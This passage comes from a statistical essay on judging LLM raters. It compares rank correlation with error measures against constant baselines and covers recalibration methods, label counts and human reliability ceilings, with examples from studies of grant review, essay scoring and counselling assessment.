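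Converting Gemma's scores to the human scale would achieve much less. In the funding call discussed earlier, beating the mean required a correlation above 0.41. With a correlation of 0.26, Gemma's mean squared error would be about 10% higher than that of giving every application the average score. With ideal correction factors, Gemma would beat this baseline, but its RMSE would be only 3% or 4% lower. A positive rank correlation therefore shouldn't reassure anyone who plans to report the converted scores.

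*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) found similar correlations in much older data, 142 applications for medical fellowships in Sweden from 1994. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold had made these applications famous with a study of sexism in peer review. The Swedish council didn't change the reviewers' original scores, so the order of the applications mattered more than the level of their scores.

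Across six LLMs, the average rank correlation with the reviewers' scores was 0.22. The highest was 0.33, for Gemma 3 27B reading only titles and summaries. With 142 applications, the 95% interval around 0.33 is about 0.17 to 0.47. The 0.33 is probably somewhat too high, because it was the best of 11 combinations of model and input. When two expert panels scored the same application, their scores correlated at 0.62, but that figure comes from only 26 applications and its 95% interval is 0.32 to 0.81.

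The models did about as well with titles and summaries as with full proposals. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the LLMs' scores were guesses based on patterns, not meaningful evaluations of the research. Such guesses can still be useful for sorting proposals, but applicants could learn to write summaries that score well.

Sandström and Thelwall suggest using LLMs to break ties between applications or to find weak ones early. The Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses LLMs to find weak proposals. It sends those with the lowest LLM scores to two experts for a quick look, and rejects the ones that both consider weak.

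The experts are essential at this level of accuracy. Under the normal model, a funder that rejected the bottom fifth of proposals using only an LLM with a correlation of 0.3 would reject about 10% of the truly best fifth. Rejecting a fifth of proposals at random would reject 20% of them.

### Departmental reviews

Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, also prefer rank correlation. They compared LLM scores with internal ratings of 58 articles from the University of Sheffield's Information School. British departments rate their own research this way to decide which articles to submit for national assessment, so they need to know which are best.

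Each LLM scored every article 30 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. Almost all the correlations between these averages and the department's ratings were significantly above zero. GPT-4o had the highest correlations, but the confidence intervals were too wide to show which model or type of input was best.

Given the articles as PDFs, Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to a constant baseline, answering 3 in 95% of 1,740 attempts. Its average scores still correlated positively with the department's ratings, because the few other answers were enough to separate some articles.

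The published scores are enough to compute a constant baseline. The department scored 3 articles as 1, 17 as 2, 24 as 3 and 14 as 4, so always answering 3 gives an MAE of 0.64. Gemini's MAE on the full text was 0.60, and most of that small advantage comes from two articles. GPT-4o's MAE on the same full text was about 0.8, clearly worse than the baseline's.

Yet GPT-4o ranked the articles fairly well. Its average score rose from 3.1 for articles at the lowest level to about 3.7 for those at the highest, and its scores had a Pearson correlation of about 0.6 with the ratings. But its scores were too high by 0.64 levels on average. With a bias that large, changing the spread of the scores could not make them beat the mean baseline. Subtracting 0.64 from every score would make their RMSE about 16% lower than the baseline's.

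That correction is an oracle, and the levels are rough. The researchers converted the department's informal ratings to a scale from 1 to 4, and they warn that the human and LLM levels aren't directly comparable. Still, a department that used MAE alone to choose a model for finding its best articles would have chosen Gemini, which gave nearly all the articles the same score.

### Why a study of taste uses MAE

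Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, argue for the opposite choice. They asked 30 people to rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, then tried to predict each person's ratings of 45 photographs held back for testing. Earlier work on this task used Spearman's rho.

They object that rho ignores the size of the errors, which is a serious problem when some people rate more generously than others or use more of the scale. They also want to compare their system's errors with how much people's own ratings change over time. MAE puts both on the same scale and can be calculated for each photograph separately.

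Their system has an LLM interview each person about their taste and uses the answers to find features of the photographs that may matter to that person. It combines these features with predictions from an image model trained on the person's earlier ratings. The full system's MAE was 0.549, compared with 0.561 for the image model alone. The difference is statistically significant but tiny on a scale with steps of half a point.

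The population mean baseline predicts the average rating that the other 29 participants gave each photograph, so it isn't a constant. It contains a lot of information about the photograph and none about the person. A fair test would also include a constant baseline for each person, set to their average or median over the 255 earlier ratings. Without that, we can't tell how much of the system's accuracy comes from knowing which photographs someone likes and how much from knowing how generously they rate.

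When people gave second ratings more than two weeks later, these were further from their original ratings than the system's predictions were. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than that person can later.

The choice of measure could explain some of this. A person's second ratings are as spread out as the first and contain fresh noise, while a model can reduce its error by staying closer to the average. Suppose the two sets of ratings have the same mean and spread and a correlation of 0.7. By the error formula, a calibrated model needs a correlation of only 0.63 with the first ratings to match the second ratings' squared error. A model with a correlation between 0.63 and 0.7 could therefore have smaller errors than the person while ranking the photographs less accurately. MAE doesn't follow exactly the same formula, but it also favors predictions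 near the average. Reporting rho as well would show how closely the model's ranking of the photographs matched each person's.

### The counselling study

Hallmen and André report how well predictions match both the order and the level of the scores, and they include an oracle constant for comparison. Their data come from 195 role-play sessions at one German university, where students practised talking to a patient worried about a tick bite, a parent unsure about vaccination, or a pupil's parent. An expert rated each student's overall performance from 1 to 5.

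Four small LLM judges scored the transcripts for qualities such as empathy, structure and active listening. A regression model combined their scores with measures of voice, gaze and facial expression to predict the expert's rating. Hallmen and André trained it on two types of conversation and tested it on the third.

| Conversation | Sessions | Spearman's rho | Model's MAE | MAE of the test mean | QWK |
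|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick bites | 57 | 0.485 | 0.741 | 0.908 | 0.381 |
| Vaccination | 53 | 0.517 | 0.751 | 0.816 | 0.215 |
| Parent and teacher | 85 | 0.598 | 0.645 | 0.754 | 0.343 |
| All | 195 | 0.533 (average) | 0.702 | 0.815 | 0.327 |

The average rho of 0.533 is higher than the 0.420 from training on the same type of conversation. Some of that difference comes from having more training data, but with equal amounts rho was still 0.506. Nearly all of the performance came from the LLM judges' scores, which gave a rho of 0.523 on their own. Asking one judge about qualities from the experts' own rating forms, instead of general qualities of a dialogue, raised its rho from 0.32 to 0.42.

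In the two medical settings, the model's ratings agreed with the expert's more closely than those of the actors playing patients or the students rating themselves. The actors' ratings had correlations of 0.33 and 0.47 with the expert's, and the students' self-ratings had correlations of 0.31 and 0.29.

The model's advantage over the constant is much less impressive. Its MAE is 14% lower overall, and 0.07 to 0.17 levels lower depending on the conversation. The constant is an oracle, meaning it is calculated from the true scores, but it is their mean rather than their median, which would minimize a constant's MAE.

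Where the model did best also depends on which of the two kinds of measure is used. It ranked the vaccination sessions better than the tick-bite sessions, but on the vaccination sessions it had a lower QWK and gained less over the constant baseline.

The predictions stay close to the middle. The average prediction is 3.28 for sessions the expert rated 2 and 3.94 for those rated 5, a difference of only 0.7 levels. The standard deviation is 0.44 for the predictions and 0.99 for the ratings. Hallmen and André conclude that the model should rank sessions and flag the weakest, and that anyone reporting its scores as levels must recalibrate it first.

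Recalibration probably wouldn't reduce the errors much, though. The average predictions at each level imply a Pearson correlation of about 0.48 over all the sessions and a calibration slope of about 1.1, so the predictions are only slightly too close together. With that correlation, the best possible RMSE is about 12% below the constant's, which is similar to the model's existing gain in MAE. Stretching the model's scores to cover the full scale would make them look more like the expert's but increase the error.

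The correlation depends partly on how Hallmen and André handled the labels. After 24 of the parent–teacher sessions, the experts switched from a five-point scale to a four-point one. In an earlier version of the model, different ways of converting the four-point ratings gave correlations from 0.40 to 0.58. The researchers chose to space the four points evenly because the resulting correlation, 0.53, was closest to the 0.51 they found when they kept the two scales separate.

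Each judge also had to pass a screening on 30 pilot sessions before it was used. It had to return readable answers at least 90% of the time, and its scores had to have an average standard deviation of at least 0.35. Two models, Gemma 4 12B and Granite 4.1 8B, failed because they gave nearly everyone the top score.

This rule rejects judges that behave like constants, and it needs no human labels. Without those labels, however, it doesn't measure whether the variation is meaningful. A judge that chose scores from 1 to 5 at random would have a standard deviation of 1.41 and pass easily. A perfectly calibrated judge with a correlation of 0.3 would have a standard deviation of about 0.30 and fail. The rule makes sense here because a regression model rescales the scores afterwards, but it would be a poor test for a judge whose scores people use directly.

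### Which uses need order, and which need level?

Ranking and selection depend only on the order of the scores. A funder with money for 50 projects, or a tutor with time to watch ten recordings, can use scores that are all two levels too high. Even weakly correlated scores are better than a random choice, but a constant is useless because it gives every item the same score. If an expert could choose instead, the LLM should have to beat the expert or save enough time to justify its mistakes.

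A fixed threshold works only if the predicted ratings are at the right level. Suppose the university in the counselling study offered extra training to every student with a predicted rating below 2.5. The experts gave 34 of the 195 sessions a 1 or a 2, but if the predictions are roughly normal, only about one prediction would fall below 2.5. The university could instead offer training to the 17% of students with the lowest predicted ratings, which requires only that the predictions rank students correctly. That works as long as each year's students are about equally good. In a strong year it would flag students who are doing fine, and in a weak year it would miss some who need help.

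Grades need to be right in both order and level, because each pupil receives an individual number and may compare it with a friend's or with last year's. The level is fairly easy to correct with some labelled examples, but no recalibration can make up for a weak rank correlation.

Estimating an average requires scores that are at the right level overall, even if they rank the articles poorly. When scores are averaged over 1,000 articles, the errors on individual articles largely cancel out and only the bias remains. GPT-4o's scores would overstate the average quality of the Sheffield articles by 0.64 levels, however well it ranked them. A constant taken from similar articles could give a better estimate.

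## Is it fair to compare an untrained model with a baseline that has seen labels?

Many LLM raters work zero-shot, with instructions but no graded examples in their prompts. A zero-shot rater has no information about whether a particular teacher gives mostly 3s and 4s, but the mean of that teacher's past grades reflects this tendency. When the LLM does worse than the mean, its defenders can object that it did so because it lacked information about how the teacher uses the scale, and that it may still have judged the essays well.

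The constant has an advantage because it has seen labels and the untrained model hasn't, but that isn't a good reason to drop it. Anyone who can check a rater against human scores could use those scores to correct the LLM as well as to compute a mean. A fair comparison gives both sides the same labelled sample. *The out-of-sample R²* (2023) similarly defines R squared for new data by comparing a fitted model with the average outcome in the data used to fit it.

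The objection is stronger for a school that has no graded essays of its own and relies on someone else's validation study. That school can't compute its own mean, so the only constants it can use are the middle of the scale and an average borrowed from elsewhere.

### Four comparisons

Four versions of the contest are worth separating, because each answers a different question. (For MAE, the median should replace the mean.)

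| LLM's scores | Constant | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Midpoint of the scale | Without any labels, are the scores closer than a blind guess? |
| Raw | Mean of the labelled sample | Should someone who has labels use the scores as they are? |
| Recalibrated on the labelled sample | Mean of the same sample | Do the scores add information once both sides know the scale? |
| From a prompt with graded examples | Mean of those examples | Does the LLM get more out of the examples than their average? |

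Always predicting the midpoint of the scale requires no labels, so it is a fair baseline for an untrained model, and some models still do worse. The LLM in the ten-essay example does worse than "always 3", and Gemma 4 31B did worse on the Hemingway sentences than "always 5", one of the two middle levels of a ten-point scale. In the audit by Lyu and Thompson, the workers' ratings averaged 6.97 on a nine-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.94, so "always 5" has an RMSE of about 2.8. Claude Opus 4.7's scores were 3.23 points too low on average, and that bias alone puts its RMSE above 2.8.

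Beating the midpoint proves little, though. An LLM that rated every answer 7 would do it easily on the same data.

Comparing the LLM's raw scores with the training mean is a harsh test of its reading ability. It is still a reasonable test for a school that plans to record the scores unchanged, because it evaluates the LLM as the school would use it.

Recalibrating the scores first shows more clearly how much information they contain. Lyu and Thompson recalibrated their judges with isotonic regression, a method explained below, and tested the results on tasks they had left out of the fitting. The average bias fell to 0.003 points or less for every judge that had rated nearly all the answers. But even the best judge's corrected scores explained only 8.5% of the variance in the workers' ratings, so their RMSE was about 4% below the constant's.

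A constant fitted to the same labels removed the average bias just as well, so removing that bias is not evidence that a judge is informative. Morandi (2026) makes the same point in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* with a "corrector" that ignores the judge and always returns the mean.

When the prompt includes graded examples, the natural baseline is the mean of their labels. It is fairly weak if there are only a few examples. For instance, predicting the mean of five random labels gives an expected squared error 20% higher than predicting the true mean.

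Examples don't guarantee that the LLM will score at the right level. Lyu and Thompson gave Qwen3.5-9B a worked example from a similar job, with people's ratings of several answers. The share of pairs in the right order rose from 56% to 59%, counting ties as half, but the average bias grew from −1.09 to −2.01 points. A set with equal numbers of examples from every level, as in the clock-drawing test, shows what each level looks like but not how common it is.

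### Four ways to recalibrate

Recalibration uses labelled items to fit a map from the LLM's scores to the human scale, then applies the map to new items.

The simplest map is a shift, which adds the average label minus the average score to every new score. On the ten essays, this lowers every score by 0.2. A shift can correct scores that are too high or too low on average, but it doesn't change their spread.

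Linear regression corrects both by fitting the line with the lowest squared error on the labelled items. For the ten essays, this is the rescaling described earlier, with a slope of 0.24.

A line still can't correct for a curved relationship, such as a rater that separates weak essays well but gives good and excellent ones nearly the same score. Morandi tested this with a simulated judge whose errors followed a curve, using GPT-4's scores in place of human labels. With 100 labels, a line and a more flexible neural network had similar MAEs. With 1,500, the network's MAE was 0.320 and the line's was 0.359, because a line can't fit a curve even with more labels.

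Isotonic regression fits the best curve that never goes down. It works in three steps:

1. Average the labels for each raw score. For the essays that the LLM scored 2, 3, 4 and 5, the teacher's grades average 3.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0.
2. Wherever a higher score has a lower average, pool the two groups. The 2s and 3s are in the wrong order, so both become 3.25.
3. Repeat until no average is lower than the one before it. Here the result is 3.25, 3.25, 3.5 and 4.0.

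Isotonic regression can correct uneven gaps between levels as well as bias and spread. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that the corrected scores have exactly the same mean as the labels they were fitted to. This flexibility also increases the risk of fitting noise. In tests on panels of LLM judges, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression overfitted when the raw scores took few distinct values, and that Platt scaling, an S-shaped curve with only two numbers to fit, was a safer default.

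*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression, fitted to 330 expert scores, to correct three LLMs that scored medical diagnoses more harshly than experts did. The correction raised the LLMs' scores and, because the maximum was still 5, compressed them into a narrower range.

Ordinal regression predicts a probability for every level instead of a single number. In its most common form, the probability that the label is at or below level j is

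P(y ≤ j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θⱼ − βx)))

where x is the raw score, β is a slope and θⱼ is the threshold between level j and the next. A five-level scale has four thresholds, so there are five numbers to fit. The thresholds needn't be evenly spaced, so the method doesn't assume that the gaps between levels are equal. It also suits any measure of error, because the same probabilities supply a mean for RMSE and a median for MAE. The calibrated answers in the LLM-Rubric study came from a neural network that also predicted a probability for each rating.

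Recalibration can't fix a poor ranking. A strictly increasing map, such as a shift or a line with a positive slope, leaves Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau unchanged. A line fitted to an unlucky small sample can have a negative slope, which reverses the order. *Quantiles, Not Points* lists isotonic regression among the methods that can't change rank correlation, but that is only approximately true. Isotonic regression never reverses a pair, but it can create ties, which can change the correlation. Merging the 2s and 3s on the ten essays raises tau from 0.29 to 0.34.

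### The refitted line on new essays

The refitted line's narrow win over the mean on the ten essays overstates the LLM's performance, because the line was fitted and tested on the same grades. The mean was too, but it benefits less because it has one fitted number instead of two. It would be fairer to predict each essay's grade after fitting both the line and the mean to the other nine essays.

| Scores | RMSE, fitted to all ten essays | RMSE, fitted to the other nine |
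|---|---|---|
| LLM, raw | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| LLM, shifted | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| LLM, linear regression | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| LLM, isotonic regression | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Now every version of the LLM's scores does worse than the mean. The most flexible map, which had looked best, is worse than the line, and the shift makes the scores worse. With so few essays, this reflects the difficulty of fitting more than the LLM's ability.

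### How many labels are enough?

With some assumptions, we can calculate when linear regression on the rater's scores starts to beat the sample mean. Suppose the scores and labels are bivariate normal with correlation r, the labels have variance σ², and the n labelled items are a random sample of those the rater will score later.

As for any training mean, the sample mean's expected squared error on a new label is

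σ²(1 + 1/n)

Regression leaves only the part of the variance that the scores can't explain, σ²(1 − r²), but it has to estimate a slope as well as an average. Its expected squared error is

σ²(1 − r²)(1 + 1/n)(1 + 1/(n − 3))

The last factor accounts for the error added by estimating the slope. An error in the slope matters more for items further from the average score, and averaging the added error over normally distributed items and samples gives 1/(n − 3). *Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction* (2008) gives the equivalent result for any number of predictors in a model without an intercept.

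The factor 1 + 1/n appears on both sides and cancels. Since 1 + 1/(n − 3) equals (n − 2)/(n − 3), regression wins on average only if

r² > 1/(n − 2)

The table shows how many labels this takes and how the RMSE changes relative to that of the sample mean. Each RMSE is the square root of the expected squared error.

| r | Labels needed to beat the mean | Change with 30 labels | Change with 100 labels | Change with unlimited labels |
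|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 103 | +1.3% | 0.0% | −0.5% |
| 0.2 | 28 | −0.2% | −1.5% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 14 | −2.9% | −4.1% | −4.6% |
| 0.5 | 7 | −11.8% | −13.0% | −13.4% |

With a correlation of 0.34, the essay LLM would need 11 labels, and the test above used nine. For most raters, a few dozen labels are usually enough to fit a line, so the correlation limits the result more than the number of labels does. *Quantiles, Not Points* found something similar on real data, where ten times as many labels reduced the MAE of methods fitted in one go by only 4.3%.

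Fitting a shift means estimating only one number, as the mean does, so estimation multiplies the expected squared error of both by the same factor, 1 + 1/n. A shifted rater therefore beats the sample mean on average at any sample size if its spread ratio is below 2r. When labels are scarce and the spread is already about right, a shift may be a better choice than a line.

These are averages over many possible samples, and any one sample can be misleading. Scores on a five-point scale also aren't normally distributed, so the thresholds are only a guide. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, derives a stricter condition that doesn't assume normal predictors. With one predictor and evenly spread scores, r² must exceed roughly 3/n, which takes about 75 labels at r = 0.2. Much of the difference arises because Tipton compares the regression with the mean of all the labels, including the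 one the regression has to predict.

Tipton also shows that the requirement rises when a few items lie far from the rest. This could matter for an LLM that gives almost everything the same score, since the few exceptions would determine the slope.

Labels can be used for selection as well as fitting. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) divides them into three sets, used to choose which LLM judges to consult, fit the correction, and decide which candidate to use. The paper compares simple ways of combining up to seven judges with a table that stores the average label for every combination of the judges' answers. The simple methods had a lower squared error in 16 of 20 tests, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11. The table did better in a simulation where the labels depended on an interaction among six judges, but only once there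 were enough labels to cover the combinations.

### Correcting a severe rater

Kucia and colleagues measured how many labelled essays it takes to detect severity, a rater's tendency to score too low. They increased the sample in steps of five until the 95% confidence interval for the average error excluded zero. Llama 3.1 70B's grammar scores were about one level too low on a scale from 1 to 5, and five essays were enough to detect this. When the same model graded whole essays with a full rubric, its bias was only −0.05, and detecting it took 515 essays in one part of the data and 1,460 in the other.

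Kucia and colleagues recommend correcting bias before trying anything more elaborate. For the grammar scores this looks like good advice. Their figures imply that the model's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the human scores. Given that correlation, the error formula gives the raw scores an RMSE about 1.8 times that of predicting the mean. Removing the bias alone, which could take only a handful of labels, would reduce the RMSE to about 0.9 times the baseline's, slightly better than predicting the mean.

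A small bias is worth correcting only when there are many labels. A shift reduces the expected squared error only when the number of labels, n, exceeds the variance of the rater's errors divided by the square of its average bias. For the ten-essay LLM, this threshold is 1.36/0.2², or 34 labels, which is why the shift did harm with nine. Detecting a bias at the usual 95% level takes about four times as many labels, so a shift can be worth making before the bias is statistically significant.

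Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, audited 12 LLMs on 977 Brazilian practice essays scored from 0 to 1,000, following a plan fixed before data collection. The models' average errors ranged from 30 points too high to 189 points too low. All 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, so correlation barely reflected these differences.

The audit doesn't include a constant baseline, but its figures imply that the human scores had a standard deviation of about 180, so always predicting their mean would give the same RMSE. Seven of the 12 models had a higher RMSE than that. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, 243, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite tied for the lowest, 165, even though Sonnet's correlation was slightly higher. Without its average bias, Sonnet's RMSE would be about 153.

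Sunkavalli later tested several corrections on essays held back from the fitting. This test wasn't in the original plan. The table gives the average RMSE over the models.

| Correction, fitted to 100 essays | RMSE |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Always the mean (estimated) | 180 |
| Quantile matching | 178 |
| Shift | 160 |
| Straight line | 154 |

A shift fitted to only ten essays reached 167. The straight line seems to have reached its lowest possible error, because √(1 − r²) times 180 is also 154 at the models' average correlation.

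Quantile matching gives the LLM's scores the same distribution as the human scores. For example, the top tenth of the LLM's scores take the values of the top tenth of human scores. This makes the spread ratio 1, and at a correlation of about 0.515, the error formula then gives an RMSE of 177 even with unlimited labels. That is a simpler explanation for the method's poor result than overfitting, which Sunkavalli blames.

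*Quantiles, Not Points* nevertheless ranks quantile matching first among 17 methods. One of its three measures rewards matching the human distribution, which is useful for reporting how many items fall at each level. Quantile matching also had a slightly lower MAE than linear regression, at 0.53 against 0.55. But the paper measures every improvement against the raw judge, so we can't tell how much of the improvement a constant would have achieved.

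### Choosing a prompt is also fitting

Trying several prompts and keeping the one whose scores agree best with human scores fits the rater to labels, even if the model itself never changes. The rater may still be called zero-shot, but the objection that only the baseline has used labels no longer applies.

Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash give marks out of 100 to 153 psychology essays from three British universities, using 27 prompts for each model. The prompts varied in how much of the rubric they included, what information they gave about the usual marks, and their instructions for reaching a score.

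| University | RMSE, best of 81 combinations | RMSE, always the mean | RMSE, worst of 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.84 | 6.95 | 10.94 |
| B | 9.74 | 11.44 | 13.89 |
| C | 6.40 | 7.02 | 10.19 |

The gap between the best and worst combinations was about 4 to 5 points, and the worst did less well than predicting the mean at every university. No prompt was best at all of them. Some prompts included information that the mean also uses, such as the share of essays that receive a First, the top class of mark. The best prompts at universities A and C included this information, along with a warning that LLMs tend to mark within too narrow a range. At university B, the worst prompt included the information and the best did not.

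The best results probably overstate how well the models perform. Corsi and colleagues chose them from 81 candidates using the same essays, about 50 per university, on which they report the results. An RMSE from 50 essays has a standard error of about 10%, so luck could account for much of the 9% advantage at university C. The mean is an oracle here too, but it can benefit far less from chance. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and have reserved another 611 essays for a proper test.

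### When the rater, the markers or the essays change

Morandi writes that any recalibration assumes that the labelled items come from the same population as the items the rater will score later, and that neither the rater nor the human markers change in the meantime.

A model update breaks the second assumption. In Sunkavalli's audit, scores fell by 133 points on average from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. Suppose a school had corrected Sonnet 4.5's bias, giving it an RMSE of about 160, and then applied the same correction to Sonnet 4.6. The RMSE would rise to about 200. The update would not affect the mean baseline, so the model would go from being more accurate than the baseline to being less accurate.

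A school can choose when to adopt a new version, but it has less control over a model that runs on a provider's computers, because the provider may withdraw the model or change it without renaming it. Sunkavalli had the models rescore the same 12 essays during the study to catch unannounced changes. The checks found none, but they showed that the provider had cut off access to Sonnet 4 partway through.

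Detecting an update's effect requires no new human labels. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays to detect. If those essays already have human scores, they can also be used to refit the correction.

Reusing a correction on a different kind of essay is riskier. The models' severity changed by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores between the Brazilian essays and a set of American ones. Switching from separate scores for each skill to a single overall score changed severity almost as much on the same Brazilian essays.

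Other changes also make the constant less accurate. If the markers become stricter, the old mean and the recalibrated LLM will both be too high by the same amount, and detecting this requires new labels. If the essays improve, the old mean stays the same, while the LLM may give higher scores.

The slope of the recalibration determines how much an LLM's recalibrated predictions change when its raw scores change. Suppose next year's essays deserve grades 0.6 levels higher, and the LLM's raw average also rises by 0.6. With a slope of 0.24, the recalibrated predictions rise by only 0.14 on average, so they miss most of the improvement. Shifted scores would rise by the full 0.6, but they have much larger errors on individual essays.

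## What should a fair report contain?

A fair report on an LLM rater lets readers compare the rater with a constant baseline, before and after recalibration, and with a human rater. Most of this fits in two small tables, shown in this section for the ten essays.

The first table shows how many labels there are at each level. Cross-tabulating them with the LLM's scores takes hardly any more room.

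| Teacher's grade | Essays | LLM gave 2 | LLM gave 3 | LLM gave 4 | LLM gave 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Eight of the ten grades are 3s or 4s, so a constant between 3 and 4 will be hard to beat.

These essays have no separate training set, so we predict each grade after fitting both the mean and the LLM's recalibration line to the other nine essays, as before. The main error measure is RMSE.

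| Measure | Mean | LLM, raw | LLM, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.89 | 1.18 | 0.94 |
| Skill score | 0 | −0.33 | −0.05 |
| Squared error minus the mean's (95% interval) | 0 | 0.61 (−0.6 to 1.8) | 0.09 (−0.2 to 0.5) |
| RMSE on the essay graded 2 | 1.78 | 1.00 | 1.66 |
| RMSE on essays graded 3 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 0.78 |
| RMSE on essays graded 4 | 0.44 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| RMSE on the essay graded 5 | 1.56 | 0.00 | 1.41 |
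| Spearman's rho (95% interval)* | undefined | 0.34 (−0.4 to 0.8) | 0.34 (−0.4 to 0.8) |
| QWK* | 0 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| RMSE, fitted to all ten essays* | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.75 |
| Share of the distance to a perfect judge* | 0% | −106% | 13% |

The rows with an asterisk use a mean and a line fitted to all ten essays, because leaving essays out distorts the order of the predictions.

Neither the raw nor the recalibrated LLM scores beat the mean on RMSE or skill score. The raw scores' RMSE is a third higher than the mean's, and recalibration removes most of that gap. A school shouldn't record either set of scores as grades on this evidence.

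Both intervals for the difference in squared error include zero, so we can't tell from ten essays which predictor is better in general. If more essays followed the same pattern and the fitted values came from a large training set, we would typically need about 20 test essays to show that the raw scores predict worse than the mean, and about 100 to show that the recalibrated scores predict better. We would need roughly twice as many in each case to be fairly sure of detecting the difference.

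The errors per level show that the LLM's raw scores are closer than the mean to the assigned grades for the essays graded 2 and 5, but further away for those graded 3 and 4. There is only one essay at each end, and looking only at extreme labels favours a scorer that exaggerates. This result is therefore a reason to collect more weak and strong essays, not evidence that the LLM recognises them.

Judging by Spearman's rho, the LLM could help choose which essays to read first, but the interval runs from a fairly strong negative correlation to a very strong positive one. QWK is positive even though the LLM's raw scores have a larger error than predicting the mean, and it falls when recalibration reduces that error. The last two rows compare the LLM with the best result possible given the noise in the teacher's grades.

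### The human ceiling

Suppose each grade y is the sum of the essay's true quality t and random noise e, which is unrelated to t and averages zero. The reliability of the grades is the share of their variance that comes from t:

reliability = var(t) / var(y)

A perfect judge would predict t exactly. Its correlation with the teacher's grades would be the square root of the reliability, because the covariance between t and y equals the variance of t. Its RMSE would be the standard deviation of the noise, which is the standard deviation of the grades times √(1 − reliability).

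If the reliability is 0.7, even a perfect judge has a correlation of √0.7 = 0.84 with a single teacher's grades. If those grades have a standard deviation of 0.8, the judge's RMSE can't fall below 0.8 × √0.3 = 0.44 in the long run. The recalibrated LLM has an RMSE of 0.75, compared with 0.80 for the constant, which is about 13% of the possible reduction.

Noise in the grades lowers the LLM's correlation. Under the same model, the observed correlation equals the correlation with true quality times the square root of the grades' reliability, so 0.34 would rise to 0.34/0.84 = 0.41 with noise-free grades, which is still weak.

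The reliability of 0.7 is an assumption, because only one teacher graded these essays, and only once. With a reliability of 0.5, the recalibrated LLM would have covered 21% of the distance, and with 0.9 only 9%. Estimating the reliability requires a second teacher to grade at least some of the same essays. If both teachers' grades are equally noisy, the correlation between them estimates the reliability.

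A second teacher is also a useful reference. If the reliability is 0.7 and both teachers' grades have the same average and spread, the second teacher's grades would have an RMSE of 0.62, about halfway between the constant and the ceiling. An LLM that only just beats the constant would therefore still be much less accurate than an ordinary human marker.

### Why two raters' agreement isn't the limit

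A model can agree with a human rater more closely than two human raters agree with each other, because both raters' scores contain noise and the model's predictions may contain less. Agreement between two raters is therefore not the highest score a model could reach, though researchers often treat it that way. In the example, two teachers' grades have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, while a perfect judge's grades would have a correlation of 0.84 with either teacher's.

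Averaging several ratings raises the highest possible correlation further. The mean of two teachers' grades would have a reliability of 2 × 0.7 / 1.7 = 0.82, and a perfect judge would correlate with it at 0.91.

*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) uses this reasoning to estimate a theoretical QWK ceiling for a perfect judge and a "human-like" ceiling for a model whose scores are as noisy as one rater's. The table gives averages for two essay collections, ASAP and ELLIPSE, where each label combines two ratings. The models all learned from human scores.

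| Essays | QWK between two raters | Human-like ceiling | Theoretical ceiling | BERT | Stronger trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP, school essays | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.926 | 0.752 | 0.817 |
| ELLIPSE, English learners' essays | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.816 | 0.538 | 0.685 |

On ELLIPSE, both models beat the agreement between raters but are far from the theoretical ceiling. The stronger models' results come from other studies with slightly different labels or test sets, so small differences in the last column mean little.

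Uto warns that the true ceiling may be lower if raters share a bias. For example, if both raters overvalue long essays, they will agree more often, and the estimated reliability will be too high. A model that had learned to reward length could then get closer to the estimated ceiling than a judge of true quality would.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, reached the same conclusion about agreement from simulations. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites their work for a case where models had an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, of 67% and humans 57%. It also warns that very noisy labels can make experts and non-experts indistinguishable. In its own experiments, models beat humans on items with uncertain labels but did much worse than humans on items with clear labels. A claim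 of human-level performance is therefore more convincing when it also holds on items where the human raters agree.

### Placing a rater between the baseline and a human

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* puts QWK results for children's short answers on a scale where human agreement is 0 and a baseline from 2012 is −1:

position = (result − human) / |baseline − human|

The best result from prompting GPT-4, now a very old model, is −1.52, meaning that it falls short of human agreement by about one and a half times as much as the baseline does. Because the baseline isn't a constant prediction, which would have a QWK of 0, this result doesn't show whether GPT-4's errors were smaller than a constant's.

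This scale makes results easier to compare across tasks, but it can be misleading when the baseline and the humans are close together, because dividing by a small gap exaggerates small differences. The report should also give the original values. A good model can score above 0 because human agreement isn't a ceiling.

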